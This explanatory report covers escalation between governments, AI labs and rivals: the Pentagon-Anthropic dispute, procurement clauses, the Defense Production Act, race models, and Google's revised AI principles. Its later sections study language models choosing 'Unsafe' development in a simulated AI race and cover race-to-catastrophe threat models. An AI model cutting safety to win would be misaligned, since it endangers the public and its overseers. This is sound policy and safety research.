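# How governments, AI companies and rival labs push one another to escalate

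## How pressure passes between governments, AI companies and rival labs

Three contests over artificial intelligence are happening at the same time. States compete with one another for the military and economic advantage that AI may bring. Governments and their AI suppliers argue over how governments may use the models they pay for. The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), compete with one another for customers and capital.

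A step in one competition often changes what it makes sense to do in another. Escalation here means a step by one party that gives the others more to lose by holding back, so that they take a further step. It doesn't require violence or ill will. An army that buys AI to protect itself escalates if a rival army then speeds up its own purchases, and a lab that drops a restriction on military work escalates if other labs start to lose business by keeping theirs.

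*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks over the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, and the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures are averaged opinions, not measured frequencies. When the panel assumed pragmatic countermeasures, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks given more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the experts do not seem to have thought the racing inevitable.

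### One demand, followed through

In a memo dated 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" (*Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, places the memo within a wider push to outpace China (Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*).

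Hegseth used the race with foreign rivals to justify a demand on American suppliers. The Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", he wrote, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had a Pentagon contract with restrictions, and it refused to give up two of them, those against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute created an opening for a competitor. The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic while, as Rosen notes, it was finalising an agreement with OpenAI.

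A developer's usage policy states what customers may not do with its model. Some of these prohibitions are red lines, which the company says it will not lift for any customer. Others are negotiable. Anthropic, for example, was reportedly willing to adapt its policy for the Pentagon on everything except the two disputed uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

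An "any lawful use" clause, sometimes worded "all lawful purposes", replaces the developer's list of limits with those set by law. In practice, as Defense One (2026) explained, a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. How much the developer concedes depends on how much the law forbids. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy and not a statute, so the department can revise it, and with it some of the limits a supplier has accepted, though it has to notify Congress within 30 days.

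There is still a reasonable case for the clause. A private company has no public mandate to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, and a commander cannot rely on a vendor who may object halfway through one. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that Congress should set these rules, rather than either side. Rosen also considers usage policies a poor substitute for public rules. As of April 2026 Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, so the parties fought over the rules in their contract.

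In substitution, a customer replaces a supplier that refuses its terms with a rival that accepts them. Hegseth prepared for this in his memo by ordering programme managers to buy systems with standard interfaces, so that the Pentagon could swap components "at commercial velocity". He also made speed a primary criterion for choosing models, with the aim of having each new one in use within 30 days of its public release. A lab that spent longer testing a model for military use would therefore give an advantage to a faster competitor.

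### Why parties that would rather hold back do not

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live beside each other with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack and gathers power to be safe. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and their preparations confirm the first group's fears. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the result as a "tightening spiral of hostility" that leaves neither side better off.

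Rivals can escalate even when none of them wants a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy, which Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open but which also threatened every country with a coast or colonies. He also quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer reasoned that if only Britain or only Russia built a line, that country would gain, but if both did, they would have spent a good deal of money for no advantage. He concluded that Britain should build and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

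Game theorists call this trap the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses and testifies against a partner who stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and both fare worse than if they had kept quiet. Two labs could face the same kind of choice if they sell similar models to one government and it asks both to drop a limit on military use. Each cell below gives Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

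| | Lab B keeps the limit | Lab B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A drops the limit | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both labs keep the limit, the government has no other supplier and buys on their terms. If one drops it, that lab takes the business. If both drop it, they share the business without the limit. When Lab B keeps its limit, Lab A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. When Lab B drops its limit, Lab A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. Lab A therefore does better by dropping its limit whatever Lab B does. The same reasoning applies to Lab B, so they end at 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each they would get by keeping their limits.

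The trap depends on that ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notation, a game is a prisoner's dilemma only if T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (4 here), R is the reward for mutual restraint (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (2), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for restraint alone (1). A lab that cares more about its limit than about the contract ranks the outcomes differently. It loses a sale by refusing alone, but it does not regard that as the worst result, and its rival's willingness to sign gives it no reason to follow.

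Jervis contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the "stag hunt", in which mutual restraint is everyone's first choice and a party defects only because it fears that the others will. Believable promises from rivals might be enough to stop AI labs from dropping their limits out of fear, but if labs drop them to win their rivals' business, somebody has to change the payoffs. Jervis lists the changes that help: a smaller loss for the party that holds back alone, a smaller gain for the one that exploits it, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a larger loss from mutual defection, and better grounds for expecting the other side to cooperate. Repetition also helps, since a party that will face the same choice again has a reason to preserve cooperation. Formal race models add speed and the chance of an accident to this framework.

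### Arms races and commercial races

Labs and states can face the same table of payoffs in very different circumstances. A state that misjudges its rival may, at the extreme, lose its sovereignty, while a company that does so loses revenue or, at worst, goes bankrupt. States also have no government above them to enforce a bargain, whereas a company operates under a state that can enforce its contracts and bind its competitors. If a law forbade every American lab to supply models for a given use, no American lab could win business by offering it, which would remove the temptation in the table.

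This remedy is difficult to apply in military AI because the government that could hold all the labs to a common limit is also the customer that wants the limit removed, owing to its own race with rivals abroad. The commercial race therefore takes on some features of the arms race. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect more of this. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects with no estimated numbers, so it can offer hypotheses but not confirm them. In the model, AI development begins as a commercial business and shifts towards serving strategic interests. An arms race may follow once governments base their decisions on a rival's relative AI power. Each side then also has a reason to damage the other's supply of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers, which ordinary commercial competitors seldom do.

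### What a government can do to a supplier

Purchasing is the mildest way governments put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed in March that its contract terms can become de facto rules well outside the military. The Pentagon has kept adding conditions. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it sent its acquisition leaders guidance meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI.

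The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that negotiates purchases for much of the government, tried something similar in March 2026. It circulated a draft clause that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose. The clause would also forbid a system to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It would affect even AI developers that never dealt with the government. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have to certify that the AI developer behind its product complied with every provision. According to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*,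 the GSA postponed the clause to a later contract update after industry asked for more time.

A government that buys from a company can end the contract or invite new bids. Rosen argues that the Pentagon could have done that with Anthropic and gone no further.

Governments can also compel companies, which is a much harsher form of pressure. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to raise output for the Korean War (Bloomberg Law, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026). Three of its seven original titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service: Title I on priorities and allocations, Title III on expanding production, and Title VII on general provisions, including a power to gather information. Many uses of the Act involve no coercion, such as the up to $150 million in Title III money for oil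 refineries that the administration announced in October 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, a history for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general means of subsidising favoured industries. President Biden, however, used Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

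Title I is the coercive part of the Defense Production Act, and Rozenshtein separates two powers within it. The first lets the President move a government order to the front of a company's queue, which happens routinely, including for software. The second, broader power lets the President force a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government used this second power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has rarely used it otherwise, and the power's limits are largely untested.

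On 24 February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Whether he could have done so lawfully depends on what counts as a new product. If the government demands a model without the contractual restrictions, it can argue that it wants an existing product on different terms. The company can answer that it doesn't sell such a product, and by default the regulations let firms reject priority orders for items they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the government arguably has the stronger case in this dispute because the allocation power is broad. An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks looks much more like a demand for a new product, and also raises unsettled free speech questions.

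Since defying an order can bring criminal penalties, a company would probably comply under protest and go to court. That makes the threat useful even if its legal basis is doubtful. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth "just needs the threat to be credible enough to change behavior". In this case, Anthropic kept its terms despite the threat.

Three days later, Hegseth turned to exclusion through a supply-chain risk designation, which shuts a supplier out of certain procurements as a danger to national security. Officials had previously used the law he invoked against vendors with links to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. Exclusion can cost a supplier far more than the lost contract if other companies that sell to the military also have to drop it. Hegseth announced that they would have to, although the courts have since disagreed about his powers. Exclusion also weakens the case for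 compulsion, because a government that calls a product too dangerous to buy will struggle to argue that it cannot do without that product.

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. In AI they have mainly covered chips, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, including those in the United States. The department lifted the order after 18 days.

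### What a supplier can do in return

A company's first source of leverage is its ability to refuse, which is stronger the longer the customer needs to find a substitute. Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and Rosen cites reports that the military was relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran during the dispute. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that same day that, even with these eight alternatives, the White House saw Anthropic as both a risk and a necessity.

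When a contract dispute is public, a lab that takes over the contract from a rival may lose consumers. The day after the government acted against Anthropic, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and some users reportedly deleted OpenAI's ChatGPT in protest at its Pentagon deal. This is thin evidence of any lasting effect on revenue.

Courts offer a firmer but slower remedy. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026, but the main rulings came only in late August and late September, and they went in opposite directions. Some defence contractors had stopped using its models before any judge ruled. A company needs other customers to survive such a wait. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February, while its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, which largely explains why it could afford to refuse.

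Companies also lobby. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on it in the second quarter of 2026. Companies can argue in Washington that a foreign rival will win if the government harms its own industry. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim made this argument on Anthropic's behalf in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), warning that misuse of the Defense Production Act would end up "weakening our hand in competition with China". Hegseth had started from the same rivalry and reached the opposite demand. Both sides probably find the argument useful because it can show that a country needs capable AI companies without settling who should decide what their models may do.

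The question in these cases is when a company's red line survives a government's demand. Survival needs a careful definition because a company can keep its red line but lose the government as a customer, or keep both if the government cannot replace it. It can also keep the wording of its red line but sign a contract that lets the government decide what the words mean.

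## What race models and experiments show about cutting safety

The prisoner's dilemma can explain why two labs drop a limit that both would rather keep, but it does not include speed or accidents. In researchers' models of AI races, players can move faster by taking fewer precautions, but a player who wins that way may cause a disaster.

### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early model that later work still cites. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability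 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Precautions can shift a score by at most 1, so if µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on them.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Gain and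 cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

and a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(en), provided that µ is smaller than en. If µ is larger, every team chooses total safety.

Under the formula, adding teams can raise the danger. Each new entrant makes a team less likely to win without cutting safety, so the team has less to lose by cutting it, while the gain from cutting stays the same.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by ∆. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own to just below s − ∆, for a payoff of about s − ∆. If it stays behind, its payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = ∆/e, so the leader cannot choose a higher safety level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes hardly any precautions. When teams know only their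 own capability, weak teams cut safety most. The table applies the paper's formulas to maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2.

| What teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams or letting them know one another's capabilities does not always make the race more dangerous. When skill matters a great deal (high µ) and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak team that cut corners is less likely to come first. For instance, with enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When enmity and µ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

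Lower enmity always helps in this model. With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in the table from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Their percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, since nobody has measured e or µ for real labs. But the model does give a reason to expect safety to suffer most when rivals are nearly level and each knows it.

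### People in a race for a prize of 100

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave people a similar choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, as two companies racing each other for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.

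The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner or tied company could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was

maximum risk × (rounds played Unsafe ÷ total rounds).

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which of three groups a pair belonged to.

In an example race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%, Company A chooses Unsafe in three rounds and Safe in six, while Company B always chooses Safe. A earns 3 × 2.4 + 6 × 1 = 13.2 from the rounds and advances 10.5 steps. B earns 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 1 = 7.8 and advances 9 steps. A wins the prize, which brings its total to 113.2, and faces a setback with probability 60% × 3/9 = 20%. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 113.2 = 90.6. B lost, so it runs no risk and keeps its 7.8.

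If both companies had always chosen Safe, they would have tied with 9 + 50 = 59 each. If B had chosen Unsafe in the same three rounds as A, each could have expected 0.8 × (12 + 50) = 49.6. The table gives A's expected payoff first.

| | B always Safe | B Unsafe in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A always Safe | 59, 59 | 7.8, 90.6 |
| A Unsafe in the same three rounds | 90.6, 7.8 | 49.6, 49.6 |

The prize and the setback make these payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. A single round isn't one, because two Unsafe players earn more in it than two Safe ones. When the maximum risk is only 10%, the setback is too small to create a dilemma. Two players who always choose Unsafe can then expect 61.2 each, compared with 59 for two who always choose Safe, so reckless play in that group isn't much evidence that players were trapped in a dilemma.

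From the second round on, the average player chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

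The rival's last move did predict whether a player chose Unsafe. The odds roughly doubled after a round in which the rival had chosen it. This fits the idea of escalation well, but the researchers found it while exploring the data and warn against reading it as cause and effect. In another of their analyses, which gave each pair its own baseline, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

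The evidence on falling behind is even weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this estimate was not statistically significant without controlling for the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, a lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The effect of a lead is hard to isolate partly because Unsafe moves create leads, so the players in front tend to be those who took risks.

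In this design, a company that loses the race can also never suffer a setback, however recklessly it played, whereas an AI disaster of the kind Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind would also harm the company in second place. When the maximum risk is 90%, this rule helps make a cautious strategy the equilibrium in Fernández Domingos and Han's simplified version of the game. A player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe opponent stays half a step behind and so escapes the setback.

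### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a group that included both experimenters repeated the race with language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared seven models, each playing against itself, with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models, all from the cheaper Flash range, chose Unsafe most often, between 73% and 83% of the time.

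Averages hide most of the difference between people and the models. A clustering algorithm sorted the sequences of play into eleven patterns. People's sequences appeared in all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Opus almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of behavior for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it had almost no predictive value for GPT-5-nano.

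Instructions affected the models' choices much more than the state of the race did. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, its rate of Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A lab or ministry that used such a model to advise on strategy could therefore get advice that reflected the attitude to risk it had written into the prompt.

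The team also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined. This doesn't refute Armstrong and his co-authors, because adding companies also reduced what each one earned when all chose Safe. The companies share a fixed benefit of 4 units per round, and each company that chooses Safe gives up 1. If all choose Safe, each earns 0.33 a round with three companies but loses 0.2 with five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

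In these larger races, GPT-5-nano did behave as the "falling behind" account predicts when the prompt did not mention the executive's attitude to risk. It chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe in 63% of decisions when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, like the pattern in the human data, arose because reckless companies had taken the lead by being reckless. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference.

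It's also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are weak evidence of what labs or governments would do, and are best taken as a warning about using language models to simulate AI races.

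### When self-interest favours stopping

In the games so far, players choose how carefully to race. Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask when a selfish player would rather stop.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the leading firm advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

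A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster over the same period. At some point, profits may grow too slowly to justify the risk, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. Competing firms can still take the technology further than a monopolist would.

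This tacit agreement depends on how quickly each firm learns what the other has done. A firm that stops alone falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing and the danger continues. If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes one equilibrium, alongside others in which both firms stop. In one of the paper's examples, though, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, whereas a continuing race leads to disaster after one period on average.

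Distrust does more damage when each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with news taking two periods on average, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop together or race to the end. At 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because racing in the example is so dangerous. If the risk of disaster were 40% lower, the first threshold would be about 38%, according to the paper's formulas.

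*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all economically valuable fields. Each state either pauses, which is safe but slow, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The variable C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to the benefit of winning safely, so at C = 2 a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The other variables are the winner's advantage W (at W = 1 the loser gets nothing), the gap in capability between the two states, and σ, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable and what it would take.

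For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these ranges.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Race, whatever the rival does | Do as the rival does | Pause, whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

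The middle column is a stag hunt, in which a moratorium holds if each side believes the other will keep to it. The stag hunt covers a wide range of costs, which suggests that verification and trust could matter even between entirely selfish states. More uncertainty and a smaller prize for the winner both make a pause easier to justify.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and one state would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. The leading state then prefers to pause once C exceeds about 1, even if its rival races. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival races, which the authors call "Subversion".

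The two papers agree that racing is rational when the lead is worth more than the danger it brings, and that the danger can become large enough to reverse this. Their results are compatible with the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that information usually makes things worse, because the kinds of information differ. A leader has a reason to cut safety if it knows that a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it knows that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find, however, that at intermediate levels of trust, faster news that a rival has stopped can at first destroy an agreement to stop together, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

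Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see the cost of losing control (C) as higher, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. This is the weakest part of the paper, because none of this evidence measures C, and a government can sign a declaration without changing what it is willing to risk. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which is evidence against their claim. Two of the seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

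Both models' results also depend on what stopping means. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their upper limit on the race no longer holds if firms can resume after stopping, although the threat to resume may also deter a rival from going on. A lab that pauses training can usually start again. If a technology stays dangerous after development ends, stopping does not remove the risk already created. A firm is then deterred by how fast the risk is growing, and firms already facing a severe risk may race for longer because they have less left to protect.

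### From two players to three linked competitions

The players in each of these games are either all firms or all states, and none of them buys the technology, threatens a supplier or changes the payoffs partway through. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic faced both rival labs and a customer that was in a race of its own.

Some of the results probably still hold with more players of the same kind. Fudenberg and Koh expect their upper limit to hold for more than two firms when each can see the others stop. Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational, based partly on the Armstrong model. They also acknowledge that they treat a nation as a single actor and leave out the "nested games" inside it, such as a governing party's wish to win the next election. A moratorium might benefit a state even if signing it would hurt the state's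 leaders.

A government that buys from the competing labs is a bigger change, because it can alter the terms on which they compete. In the Armstrong model, a contract that only one lab can win would raise e, because each lab then minds more if a rival succeeds. Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release makes delay more damaging to a lab, which has much the same effect as lowering µ. Both would increase the danger, but the government could reduce it by paying for safety tests or holding every supplier to the same limits. The model doesn't include a customer, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a two-lab game will understate the pressure to cut safety when the buyer is in a hurry and overstate it when the buyer insists on caution.

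Restraint is also narrower in the race models than in the disputes, because in the models it means taking precautions that slow development. A red line against mass surveillance reduces a lab's sales, but removing it does not make the next AI model arrive any sooner. The finding that people copy a reckless rival therefore applies fairly directly to skipped safety tests but only by analogy to contract terms.

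In the experiment, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, and in the other models, a disaster hurts every player. Players therefore have a selfish reason to be careful. When a government uses a lab's AI to watch or target people, the harm can fall on those people instead of the lab or the government, so neither has that reason to be careful.

A lab can also walk away, but participants in the experiment had to choose Safe or Unsafe in every round, and they could avoid risk only by accepting that they might lose the prize. None of these models includes the kind of outside income that helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms.

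Unlike a two-player table, a simulation game can show how several governments and companies react to one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018 in which participants act as both governments and firms and explore how AI might develop. A player who runs a government can pressure a company in response to another government's move, and the company's rivals can then respond.

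This realism comes with weaker evidence. The paper's insights come from three senior facilitators, who answered structured questions from a specialist in eliciting expert judgement. The facilitators could observe how players reacted to one another, but they ran no controlled comparisons to show what caused those reactions. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers had a reason to make those risks prominent. And players who give way to a government in the game don't lose customers or staff by it. Companies in real disputes had to live with the consequences of their choices, though such disputes are few and differ from one another in many ways at once.

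## Google: from leaving Project Maven to classified military work

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its staff objected, and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2025 it withdrew that promise, and in 2026 it signed a much broader contract despite similar objections. Few companies have faced nearly the same choice twice, so comparing Google's two decisions may help identify what changed in between.

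### A small contract and a public promise

Under Project Maven, the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Fortune, 2026) describes this analysis as part of the military's targeting work. Google's contract was small, worth $9 million according to AI and Faith's *AI at Google* (2018).

In April 2018 employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the Project Maven partnership. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports more than 4,000 signatures. Dozens of employees resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. In response, Google said around the start of June that it would not renew the contract. Palantir, a data analysis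 company, took over the work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application it would "not design or deploy". These were weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; technologies likely to cause overall harm; and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

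These pledges still allowed plenty of military work. In the same document, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons pledge may not even have ruled out Maven, since software that analyses drone footage may not "directly facilitate" an injury. Google also said that in judging a use it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, a distinction that became important eight years later.

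At first, the pledges did seem to make Google give up business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract, as GZERO Media reported that week. Alex Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes the withdrawal to the principles. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, and resigned over the 2026 deal, so he is a well-placed source but also a committed critic.

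### What Google removed in 2025

Google returned to large defence contracts before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Its competitors were also seeking defence work, and in November 2024 *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* (Hays, 2024) described military contracts as the industry's new prize.

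On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its public AI principles. Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) confirmed this from screenshots. All four prohibitions in the passage were still there on 30 January, according to a newspaper report reposted by Jewish World Review.

Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the revision in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that companies and governments now had common frameworks for using it safely. Without naming China, they also pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI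 that "supports national security".

Google replaced the prohibitions with a promise to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Its 2018 principles already included a similar test for AI projects in general, but they banned the listed weapons and surveillance regardless of the benefits. After the revision, Google could approve either if it judged the benefits large enough, although it still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

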